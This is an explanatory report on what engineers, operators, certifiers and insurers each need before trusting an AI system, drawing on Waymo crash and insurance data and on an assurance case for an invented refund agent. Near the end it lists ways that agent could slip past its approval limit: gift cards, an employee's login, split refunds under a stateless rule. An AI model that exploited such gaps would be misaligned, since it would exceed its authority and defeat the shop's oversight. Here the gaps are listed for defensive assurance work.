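# What engineers, operators, certifiers and insurers each need shown before they trust an AI system

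## What does it mean for someone to trust an AI system?

Trust in an AI system is one party's willingness to depend on that system for a given task, at some risk to itself. Passengers trust a driverless car in this sense when they ride in it, and a hospital trusts software when it lets the software sort its scans. Psychology studies how people come to depend on each other and on machines, while trust also matters in engineering, law and insurance, where people decide whether to build, buy, approve or cover a system. These fields have no settled vocabulary for trust. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for people who test military systems, reports more than a hundred academic definitions of trust in technology and over 60 scales for measuring it.

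Four parties make most of the decisions. Engineers, including the suppliers of the system's parts, design, train, integrate or update it. Operators put it into use and supervise it. Certifiers decide, independently of the engineers, whether it meets a law or a standard. Insurers agree, for a premium, to pay for losses it causes.

An invented case involves all of them. An online shop uses an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as produce text. The agent can read orders, answer customers and refund their cards. A small software firm built it on a language model rented from a much larger company.

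### Who trusts what, and for which task

In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Singh and Mayer define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party for a particular task, when one cannot monitor or control that party. The definition comes from a 1995 model of trust that Mayer co-wrote. Applying it requires specifying who trusts, what they trust, and for which task. The shop's owner may trust the refund agent to tell customers when a parcel will arrive but not to pay out $500. The customer, who has different things to lose, may trust it to pay the refund but not to say when the parcel will arrive.

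A claim about trust causes confusion when it leaves out who trusts the system or what they trust it to do. SERC's *Archimedes Workshop 2024 Workshop Report* (2024), from a meeting of American and European systems engineers, mentions a survey in which 85% of Americans were fearful or unsure of self-driving technology. We know whose trust was surveyed, but few of them can have ridden in such a car, and "self-driving technology" covers many tasks. The report distinguishes two of these tasks, noting that a person may trust a vehicle's brakes without trusting its decisions about when to brake.

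Trust also differs from use. Singh and Mayer point out that people rely on things they distrust when they have no alternative. Overworked operators also rely on systems they distrust, according to research reviewed for the US space agencies in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022). If the shop has dismissed its support staff, its continued use of the agent is poor evidence of trust.

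### What makes a system trustworthy

Trust is a state of whoever trusts the system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". This means that someone must be able to check that ability, and that the same system can be trustworthy for one stakeholder but not another. For example, an AI agent that handles refunds may meet the expectations of a shop that wants it to stay within a budget, but not those of a regulator that expects it to treat customers alike.

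*A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, defines trustworthiness as a system's real competency, given its authority and the consequences of what it might do, whether or not anyone can measure that competency. A refund agent that never makes a mistake and keeps no records is fully trustworthy under this definition but not under the ISO/IEC one, because nobody could tell it from a lucky one. The ISO/IEC definition is more useful for parties who must decide on evidence, but MITRE's makes the role of authority clearer. An agent that is good enough to refund $20 unsupervised may not be good enough to refund $2,000, even though its software is the same.

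The 1995 model divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence at the task, benevolence is how far the trusted party looks after the truster's interests, and integrity is how consistently it keeps to values the truster accepts. The model came from research on people and organisations, and benevolence is hard to apply to software, which has no goodwill towards anyone. Singh and Mayer therefore judge the AI together with the organisation that uses it. In their example, a bank's AI favours married applicants for mortgages. A married couple who disapprove of this discrimination could rate the bank's system high on benevolence, because it helps people like them, but low on integrity. Likewise, if the shop sets its agent to refuse every borderline claim, the agent is benevolent towards the shop but not towards the customer.

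Engineers are best equipped to assess ability, for which SERC says they have well-established tools. For benevolence, they need ethics and law to specify which behaviour counts as good. Integrity requires norms written down beforehand, such as the shop's published refund policy, so that others can compare the system's conduct with them. Singh and Mayer use "trustworthiness" for the truster's own assessment of the other party, while SERC and Razin and Alexander use it for a property of the system. The second usage is safer here, because an assessment can be wrong.

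Standards and engineering papers usually go further and list characteristics, single properties that count towards trustworthiness. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, went through more than 60 papers and standards and sorted the terms they found into eight groups:

- functionality, reliability and robustness, which concern whether the system does its job, does it consistently, and copes with adverse or changed conditions;
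- security against deliberate attack or misuse;
- compatibility with other systems, and usability for people;
- "regulatability", meaning how easily others can verify, explain and understand the system;
- ethical conduct, including fairness and the avoidance of harm.

That scheme has no separate heading for safety. The same paper also reports a list of twelve terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does include safety, along with accuracy, privacy, transparency and accountability. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) cites a list of nine. Security and reliability appear in all three. The other terms vary, and some of that variation is reasonable, since a calculator needs fewer characteristics than a system that advises doctors. Chance and colleagues therefore want the interested parties to pick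 the relevant characteristics for each application and rank them by risk before testing begins. For the refund agent, security, accuracy, privacy and fairness would come near the top and physical safety near the bottom. Much of that order would reverse for a driverless car.

Checking each characteristic on the list separately is not enough, partly because the characteristics affect one another. Mattioli and colleagues add that trustworthiness depends not only on the product but also on how people made it, which tools they used, who they were and who made the decisions. A party that asks to see the small firm's testing procedures as well as its test results is asking for this kind of evidence.

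### Why nobody can build trust in

Tate (2021) argues that it is a mistake to say developers should "build in" trust, as companies and governments often do, and that the mistake comes from treating trust as a single thing. The paper, *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, was written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government.

Tate's evidence is mostly how people use the word "trust". He quotes three defence experts who wrote that testing should build trust with both the commander who deploys a system and the operator who decides whether to hand it a task. Tate replies that these are different needs. The commander needs good grounds for authorising the system. The operator needs to rely on it to the right degree (researchers call this calibrated trust), which depends on the interface, training and familiarity as well as test results. Congress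 wants a justification for the money it spends. The public wants to believe that the system serves national security within acceptable ethical limits.

Tate argues that designers can't build appropriate trust into an AI system on their own, the way a watchmaker can build accuracy into a watch. Such trust depends on the people who will use the system, buy it or live alongside it, and finding out what they need will often take trial and error with them. Greater transparency won't be enough either, because an explanation that helps an operator will generally not be the one that satisfies a regulator, even though the metaphor suggests that every observer sees the same truth.

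One case in the paper shows how much audiences can differ in what persuades them. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service after a long grounding, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This was irrelevant to regulators, but passengers might well have found it persuasive.

Early design decisions matter a great deal for trust, but they are not enough to produce it. Tate quotes two engineers, Palmer and Zwillinger, who say that trust is like quality, and that developers must build it in from the start because they cannot add it afterwards. Tate answers that they really mean trustworthiness, which seems right. Even so, he says that developers must build the machine's side of any cooperation with people into the hardware and software at design time, and that later changes to training or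 the interface cannot in general repair it.

Tate's paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments, but later evidence supports him, at least on transparency. Razin and Alexander, who build on his work, cite studies in which explanations undermined people's trust in systems that deserved it, and others in which the mere appearance of transparency raised trust.

In place of trust as a single thing, Tate proposes a definition of a trustworthy system in three parts:

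1. When people use it correctly, it dependably does well what it is meant to do.
2. When people use it correctly, it dependably does nothing undesirable.
3. The people it is meant to work with will dependably use it correctly.

The refund agent meets the first condition if it pays customers what the shop owes them. It meets the second if it also doesn't pay fraudsters or give one customer another's address. But if the shop requires an employee to approve every refund above $200, and after several hundred sensible requests the employee starts clicking "approve" without reading, the system fails the third condition even though the software hasn't changed. Tate's own example is a self-driving car that needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. He also cites software for spotting cancers in medical images, which improved doctors' performance in controlled experiments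 but raised costs without improving detection in clinical practice. The main study behind that example dates from 2015, so it is weak evidence about current medical AI, but it shows that a good laboratory result doesn't establish that a system meets the third condition.

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. The evidence determines how much assurance a system has, while Tate says the amount it needs depends on who has to trust it and on the risks and benefits. He reserves "assured" for systems that satisfy a regulating authority, but he also writes about the assurance a vendor needs about profit and liability. The wider sense makes more sense here because engineers, operators, certifiers and insurers each decide whether to trust a system. A system can be trustworthy but lack assurance. Tate notes that early civil engineers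 often found it easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could support. To provide assurance, he proposes an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, with a different argument for each audience.

### What each party answers for and stands to lose

Aerospace researchers distinguish the groups that need to trust a system by what each is responsible for, what it could lose and what it expects. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes research on aircraft automation in which operators, engineers and managers differed on all three. Where these groups understood each other's position, they came to trust one another, and that led to greater trust in the automation. The paper also draws on an earlier MITRE study to list what other groups, including regulators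 and insurers, have at risk. It applies the same three criteria to AI that helps control aircraft and spacecraft.

The scheme fits certifiers and insurers less well. Hobbs and Li group regulators with the buyers of a system and make both responsible for achieving the mission's goals. But a certifier who was responsible for the mission would have a reason to approve the system without enough scrutiny. Tate describes the job more accurately, saying that regulators need assurance that the system conforms to laws, regulations and standards. For insurers, the aerospace papers give only the stakes. The insurer's other two entries in the table and the certifier's expectations are inferences from the work these parties do.

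| Party | Answers for | Stands to lose | Expects of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | A system that performs well | Reputation, jobs, investors' money, future business | That operators use the system as its designers intended |
| Operator | Getting the job done, with the tool used as intended | The job itself, money, employment, sometimes life | That the system performs acceptably, without serious errors or bias |
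| Certifier | A sound judgement that the system meets the law or standard | Reputation, employment, public trust | That engineers hand over complete and honest evidence |
| Insurer | Paying the losses it has agreed to cover | The company's money, employment | That engineers and operators describe the system and its use truthfully |

Customers and bystanders also have a stake, often the largest, but they seldom see any evidence and mostly depend on the certifier to review it for them.

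In the refund case, the small firm and the model company are both engineers, and the shop is the operator. An outside auditor who checks the agent against a security standard would be a certifier. An insurer might cover the shop against wrong payments, or the small firm against a claim from the shop.

One company can fill several of these roles. In Singh and Mayer's example, one company builds an ordinary hire car, another owns it, the customer drives it and a contractor maintains it, whereas a driverless-taxi company might do all four jobs itself. A shop that rewrites its agent's instructions to make refunds stricter has changed what the system does, and to that extent has become an engineer, perhaps without realising it. A retailer large enough to absorb its own losses is its own insurer. Only the certifier has to stay separate from the engineers, because otherwise its judgement is worth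 little.

The parties also get involved at different points in a system's life. During design, the small firm and the shop decide what the agent is for and how much it may pay out. Training mostly happens earlier, at the model company, which probably doesn't know the shop exists. The firm then tests the agent, and an auditor or the shop's own management approves it. Tate observes that each step carries an implied argument that the system is ready for the next, and that evidence good enough to justify a trial is not enough for full release. In operation, the agent deals with real customers, some of them dishonest. Updates follow, and the model company may replace the underlying model with no visible change on the shop's screens, which reopens questions that testing and approval had settled. At retirement, somebody has to switch the agent off, take over its open claims and decide what to do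 with the customers' records.

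## Why can the same record satisfy one party and not another?

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes full figures for how far they drive, so outsiders can work out how often they crash. Engineers, operators, certifiers and insurers can all consult this record, but they use it to make different decisions.

| Decision | Loss if wrong | Unit measured | Time span | Confidence needed |
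|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer: release this version | The same fault in every car, injuries, a recall | Failures per mile driven by this version, in each kind of situation | Until the next version | High, and before the version has driven far |
| Operator: send the cars out today | A crash or a blocked road, or a day's fares lost to needless caution | Incidents per trip in today's weather, on today's streets | One day | Moderate, because the operator can call the cars back |
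| Certifier: permit a fleet | Injuries and deaths among people who never chose the risk, and public trust | Crashes and injuries per million miles, against human drivers | Until the next review of the permit | High for severe harm |
| Insurer: cover a year's claims at a price | Claims that exceed the premiums | Claims per mile or per car, times the cost of each | The policy year, plus the years it takes to settle its claims | Enough to set a price, with a surcharge for doubt |

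Here, Waymo is both engineer and operator, and government regulators act as the certifier. The entries follow from what each party can do about a mistake, since no standard sets them. An operator that can take its cars off the road within an hour can act on weaker evidence than a regulator that issues a lasting permit. An insurer can sell cover while knowing fairly little about the risk, if customers will pay a premium high enough to make up for its uncertainty.

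### How many miles without a death?

Deaths matter most to the public, but they are too rare to measure quickly. Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without one. If its true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − *r*. The chance of getting through all *n* is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which for a small *r* is very close to e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after such a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

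e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, or about 3.

If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were higher than that, the fleet would have had at least one death more than 95% of the time. The rule assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the others.

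About 100 people die on American roads every day, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, and Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, according to Waymo's public safety page. That is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 88 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive three times that distance, about 263 million miles, without a death to show that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. (At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, it would need 250 million.) Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) gave the total as 220 million, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter.

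That looks like just enough, but the comparison mixes two units. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure counts one death against both cars' miles, while a fleet's record counts the whole crash against the fleet's miles alone. The fairer benchmark is how often a human-driven vehicle is in a fatal crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports 4,895 such involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million, in the urban areas where Waymo operated, excluding freeways. Against that benchmark, 136 million miles without a fatal crash are enough, which cuts the requirement almost in half.

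The same reasoning applies to a record with a few fatal crashes, except that the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one crash, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

| Fatal crashes so far | Highest plausible rate after 271 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 136 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 215 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 286 million |
| 3 | 2.9 | 352 million |

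Public data don't show which row applies to Waymo, because the company doesn't give a separate count of fatal crashes. It says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It does report crashes with "serious injury or worse", and its figures imply about three, so at most about three were fatal (excluding any for which it could not obtain a police report). If none or one was fatal, the fleet has already shown a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. If two were fatal, it falls just short, and if three were, it would need another 80 million miles to show this.

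The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of reaching 136 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet five times safer would still fail nearly half the time. So a fleet that hasn't passed may still be very safe, and a regulator who required a pass would keep some good systems off the road for years.

The crash record gives an engineer weaker evidence, because Waymo's total pools every version of its software and the engineer has to decide about the newest one. If a version had driven 25 million miles without a fatal crash, its fatal crash rate could still be as high as 12 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human figure. By the time the company had better evidence, it would probably want to release another version. Waymo therefore says that it uses a safety case, rather than the crash record, to decide whether a version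 is safe enough. A safety case is a type of assurance case, and Waymo's compares test results for the vehicle, its driving and its operation with acceptance criteria. Waymo then uses the crash record to check whether that process has been working.

### What the crash record shows

Non-fatal crashes are common enough to compare. The most thorough comparison by people outside Waymo is a July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body.

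Companies that operate driverless cars must report crashes to the federal government. Until June 2025, the rules covered almost any physical contact, so the reports include a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to tell the police only about injuries and about damage above some threshold, often $1,000, and over half of American crashes never reach the police. Comparing the two sets of reports directly would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

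To correct for this, Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates, which cut 1,692 reports to 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, had a human at the wheel or weren't really crashes, which left 736. They read the company's description of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on an answer, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

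The researchers calculated the human crash rate from police reports and mileage estimates for the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Crashes that injured someone were 81% less frequent. Waymo's overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

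The result depends heavily on how the researchers read those descriptions. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the final sample. Counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers marked as a definite "yes" would give 0.5, which is 88% lower than the human rate. Counting every scrape would have been unfair, and including the "maybe" cases was the cautious choice. As a check, the researchers looked for signs that police had been involved and found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases, which supports their coding. However, the companies wrote the descriptions, often without much detail and nearly always with some of the text redacted.

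Car insurers and insurance associations pay for all of the institute's work, according to the web page for the study by Teoh and colleagues. Insurers therefore paid for some of the best independent evidence in Waymo's favour, so it is harder to attribute their doubts to hostility.

Waymo's own comparison is more recent and covers more than five times the distance. Over 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse. The last figure compares the three or so crashes already mentioned with the 58 predicted by the human benchmark. Even with so few crashes, the gap is too wide for chance to explain. If the benchmark is exact, the true reduction is very likely above 85%. The evidence on deaths is weaker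 because, at the human rate, there would be only about six fatal crashes over that distance.

Swiss Re, a reinsurer that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies that count insurance claims instead of crashes. Waymo says that over 3.8 million miles, property damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no bodily injury claims. By the rule of three, zero injury claims over that distance is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8 per million miles. The later study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were almost the same, at 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims.

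This is closer to what an insurer needs, because insurers pay for claims rather than crashes themselves. But the studies aren't independent of Waymo, whose head of risk and insurance, Tilia Gode, is among the authors. The reductions Waymo reports are also in how often people claimed, not in how much the claims cost.

### Compared with which human driver?

On injury crashes, the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues and Waymo's page agree closely, at 81% and 82%, but this is partly a coincidence because their human benchmarks are very different. For San Francisco, the IIHS study puts the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71, more than five times as high.

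Part of the gap arises because Waymo adjusts for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which raises its benchmark by nearly half. Geography probably explains most of the rest. The IIHS study covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo uses the counties where it operates and gives extra weight to the parts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Waymo also counts more injuries for its own cars, 0.67 per million miles against 0.31 in the IIHS study. For San Francisco, Waymo's method gives a 90% reduction and the IIHS method gives 76%.

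Waymo's benchmark is better for estimating what would have happened if people had driven the same miles. But it needs more modelling, and Waymo, which has the most to gain, did that modelling itself, although it publishes the data and has put the method through peer review. A regulator could therefore reasonably prefer the cruder benchmark, though both give results in the same direction.

Some critics object to comparing the cars with the average driver. Streetsblog USA (2026), which covers transport from the side of walkers, cyclists and transit riders, called the human safety bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues partly agree, writing that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a fleet "safe". The human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. A sober and attentive driver would be a tougher comparison, but nobody can calculate such drivers' crash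 rate properly without knowing how many miles they drive, which nobody does. Before releasing its software, Waymo does compare it with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger.

Jonathan Adkins makes the opposite complaint. He heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), a body for state road safety officials. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he says people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

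These benchmarks suit different decisions. A regulator choosing between more robotaxis and more of the current traffic should compare the robotaxis with that traffic, including its drunk drivers. An engineer judging whether a car should have avoided a particular collision should compare it with a good driver. An insurer needs to compare the car with the drivers it already covers, at the prices it already charges them.

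Empty cars further complicate the comparison because they have no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. In the IIHS study, about half of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes did. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole result.

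A robotaxi's injury record can look better or worse depending on which miles are counted. If the robotaxi drives two miles for every mile it carries a passenger, an 82% reduction per vehicle mile becomes 64% per passenger-carrying mile, which is still a large improvement over people who drive themselves and make no empty trips. A city concerned with both traffic and injuries would use the 64% figure, while an insurer that charges by vehicle mile would use the 82%.

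### What regulators and operators need besides a crash rate

The choice between a total and a rate can change what a record seems to show. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in the city tripled as the fleet grew, although crashes per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. A passenger choosing a ride cares about the rate, but the city's police and hospitals have to deal with the total.

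Some harms are not counted in either figure. In July 2026 the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency for vehicle safety, said that self-driving companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Shepardson, 2026, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles*). A robotaxi that delays an ambulance may cause serious harm without a collision, so it could do this every week and still have an excellent crash rate.

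A good record on some roads may also give a regulator little evidence about others. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes covers only ordinary streets, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles to make a comparison there. California's regulators still had to decide about freeways, and their evidence was a handful of incidents.

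Applying the record to a new city requires similar caution. Philadelphia, where Waymo has been testing, was not part of the IIHS study. Some of its council members have joined religious leaders, unions and rideshare drivers in asking the state to halt Waymo until it answers concerns about safety and jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record* (2026). Crash data from Phoenix may help address the safety concerns, at least for driving in good weather, but not the concerns about jobs.

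A regulator who grants a permit also has to know when to withdraw it. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but that the present data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Companies must report crashes but not miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage private. The IIHS researchers also had to read every crash description by hand, and they published results for 2021 to 2024 in the middle of 2026, when the cars were already running newer software on more kinds of road. The institute wants companies to report their mileage by month and place in a standard form, so that anyone can calculate an up-to-date crash rate.

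An operator has to decide sooner than that. Waymo suspended its Atlanta service in May 2026 because its cars couldn't cope with floods, according to a note alongside *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Jergler, 2026). Waymo's injury crash rate in Atlanta is 87% below its human benchmark, but that average is little help in deciding whether to send cars into standing water on a given morning. The operator needs to know how the cars behave in floods, where the water is, and how quickly staff can get a stuck car off the road. None of the five cities in Waymo's figures gets much snow either, so the record can't show an operator how the cars would handle a northern winter.

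### What an insurer still cannot price

In the United States, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) holds that insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they can price automated miles differently from human-driven ones. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reported this position about two weeks before IIHS announced its full study, so NAMIC was not responding to the study's results, which address only part of its objection.

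**Frequency** is how often people claim. Fewer crashes should bring fewer claims, and the Swiss Re studies suggest that they do. But IIHS excluded about four-fifths of Waymo's driverless incidents as minor knocks that a reasonable person wouldn't call the police about. An insurer that covers damage to the cars themselves may have to pay for some of them.

**Severity** is the cost of a claim. Neither the crash studies nor Waymo's safety page reports it, and you can't work it out from a count of injuries, because one broken leg may cost far more than another once lawyers are involved.

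The cause of a crash affects who pays. Waymo doesn't report fault, which it regards as a legal question. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 driverless crashes. That is encouraging for Waymo's liability insurers, but a court would want more than researchers' interpretations of the company's own crash descriptions. When the car is at fault, someone also has to find out whether the cause was software, a sensor, a remote assistant or poor maintenance, because a different policy may cover each.

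A driverless car is likely to cost more to repair than an ordinary car. Teoh and colleagues point out that its expensive sensors are in exposed places, where a very minor impact can damage them and put the car out of service. They excluded this expense from their test of which crashes mattered because it would have made the comparison with humans unfair, but an insurer still has to pay it.

Actuaries, who work out insurance prices, call data credible when there are enough claims that chance no longer dominates the average. One traditional standard requires enough claims that the count would fall within 5% of its expected value nine times out of ten. Random variation in a count of *N* claims is about √*N*, so 1.645/√*N* must be no more than 0.05, which takes about 1,082 claims. Waymo's record to June 2026 contains about 180 injury crashes, enough to estimate the injury-crash rate to within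 about 12% at the same probability. That might be precise enough for estimating how often claims occur, but estimating how large they are takes far more data, because the largest claims can be hundreds of times the size of the smallest.

Most insurers will be slow to get claims data on self-driving cars. The actuarial firm Milliman expects cars that can drive without supervision to make up less than 3% of insured vehicles in the United States by 2035 (Cueto, 2026, *Carriers urged to match AV spending to adoption*). If a few large fleets own most of these cars, most of the claims data will belong to those fleets and their insurers.

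Underwriters, who decide on cover and its price, also fear juries. *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that a leading underwriter warned in October 2026 that lower injury rates may not curb robotaxi losses in American courts. A "nuclear verdict" is the industry's term for a very large jury award. The fear is plausible because the defendant after an ordinary crash is often a private person with a modest policy, whereas after a robotaxi crash it is a large technology company whose design choices the court will examine. There are still too few such verdicts to show how much juries will award, so insurers have to set this year's prices on a judgement about the future.

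The crash researchers and the insurers can both be right, because an insurer's expected cost depends on both the frequency of claims and their average size. Suppose human drivers produce 1,000 claims a year at an average of $10,000, or $10 million in total. A driverless fleet covering the same miles has 90% fewer claims, but the average claim is eight times as large, so the total is 100 claims at $80,000, or $8 million. The roads are much safer, but the insurer's expected cost has fallen by only 20%. If the average claim were ten times as large, the insurer would save nothing.

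The same average may also come from much less predictable losses. Suppose that 99 of those 100 claims cost $20,000 each and the last is a jury award of $6 million. The total is still about $8 million, but one case accounts for three-quarters of it. If such awards occur at random, once a year on average, the insurer will have none in 37% of years and pay about $2 million. In 26% of years it will have two or more and pay at least $14 million. An insurer could see several quiet years, cut its prices and then lose everything it had earned. It needs to know how often large awards occur, which a count of crashes per million miles doesn't measure.

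Even so, at least one insurer thinks it can already price automated miles differently. Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile while the car's self-driving software is engaged, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). Robotaxis already on the road also need insurance. PYMNTS counts 38 American states that have rules on how much liability cover a driverless vehicle needs. Arkansas sets the lowest minimum, $750,000, and California the highest, $5 million. In the example above, the $6 million award would exceed even California's minimum, and the company would pay the rest itself unless it had bought more cover.

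In September 2026 Waymo announced an arrangement with Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz, for its planned European service. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) reports that it covers motor fleet insurance, general and product liability, claims handling, vehicle recovery and safety research. Waymo plans to launch in Munich at the end of 2027 and is preparing a service in London, so Allianz agreed to the arrangement before there were any European claims to study. Allianz has some advantages over an insurer that sees only the published crash rates. German civil courts have no juries, which removes one of the American underwriters' worries. Allianz will also help handle claims and recover the cars, so it should learn what caused each loss and what the repair cost. The two companies may publish joint research once the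 service has data.

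## What must the engineers show, and to whom?

Engineers must decide whether to release a system before it has a record like Waymo's. The small firm behind the shop's refund agent has a design, some test results and whatever the model company has told it about the language model. It must use these to judge which serious mistakes the agent could make and how often one would get past its defences.

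The people who make the final decision may not understand the technical work. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) expect executives with limited technical background to decide whether to release the most advanced models. Engineers therefore have to present their doubts as clearly as their results.

The firm also has to pass on part of what it knows. The shop needs to know which requests the agent handles badly and which jobs its own staff must do, such as approving large refunds. An auditor needs the whole argument, including failed tests and open doubts. An insurer needs to know how much money the agent could pay out before anyone noticed. It also needs to know whose model the agent runs on, since a fault in that model could affect many shops at once.

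### A claim and its support

An assurance case organises this knowledge as an argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the car, healthcare and building industries have since adopted them. A single claim about the refund agent fits on a page, but *LLMs as Judges* (2025) mentions that a safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

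A firm that claims "no refund above $200 is paid without a person's approval" has to define its terms. If "refund" means only a payment to a card, the agent could hand out a $300 gift card without approval and the claim would still be true. "Above $200" should refer to the total refunded on one order, and "approval" should mean that an authorised employee has agreed to that amount for that order.

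Next comes the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe it as a hierarchy in which smaller claims support each larger one, and evidence supports the smallest. Evidence can be a test result, a measurement, or an inspection of the system or of how people built it. For the refund agent, the hierarchy might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt to settle |
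|---|---|---|
| The agent can send customers money only through the shop's payment system | A list of every account and password the agent holds, and attempts to pay by other routes | The agent may also be able to issue gift cards |
| The payment system blocks any refund that takes an order's total above $200, unless it finds a matching approval | Analysis of the rule, and tests just below, at and above the limit | Two refunds of $150 may pass as separate requests |
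| Only an authorised employee can create an approval | Access settings, and attempts by the agent to create one | The agent may be running under an employee's login |
| Nobody can change the rule without a second person's review | Access settings and the record of past changes | A supplier's update may reset the rule |

If all four smaller claims are true, the main claim follows. The argument also rests on assumptions that the firm doesn't prove here. One is that all prices are in dollars. If the shop starts selling in euros and the payment system compares amounts without checking the currency, it will let through a refund of €200, which is worth more than $200. The firm should write this assumption down because the shop is the one likely to break it.

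Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn part of the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a bank record of a $300 refund that nobody approved. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim. For example, the firm may discover that it ran its tests on a copy of the payment system with different settings. The claim might still be true, but those tests no longer support it.

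The split refund is a realistic defeater. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a checkpoint that sits between an agent and the tools it uses. In one AWS example, a "refund-agent" may process only refunds below $500. The rules are written in Cedar, a language that evaluates each request without regard to earlier ones (InfoQ, 2026). Under a $200 limit of this kind, two $150 refunds on one order would both go through.

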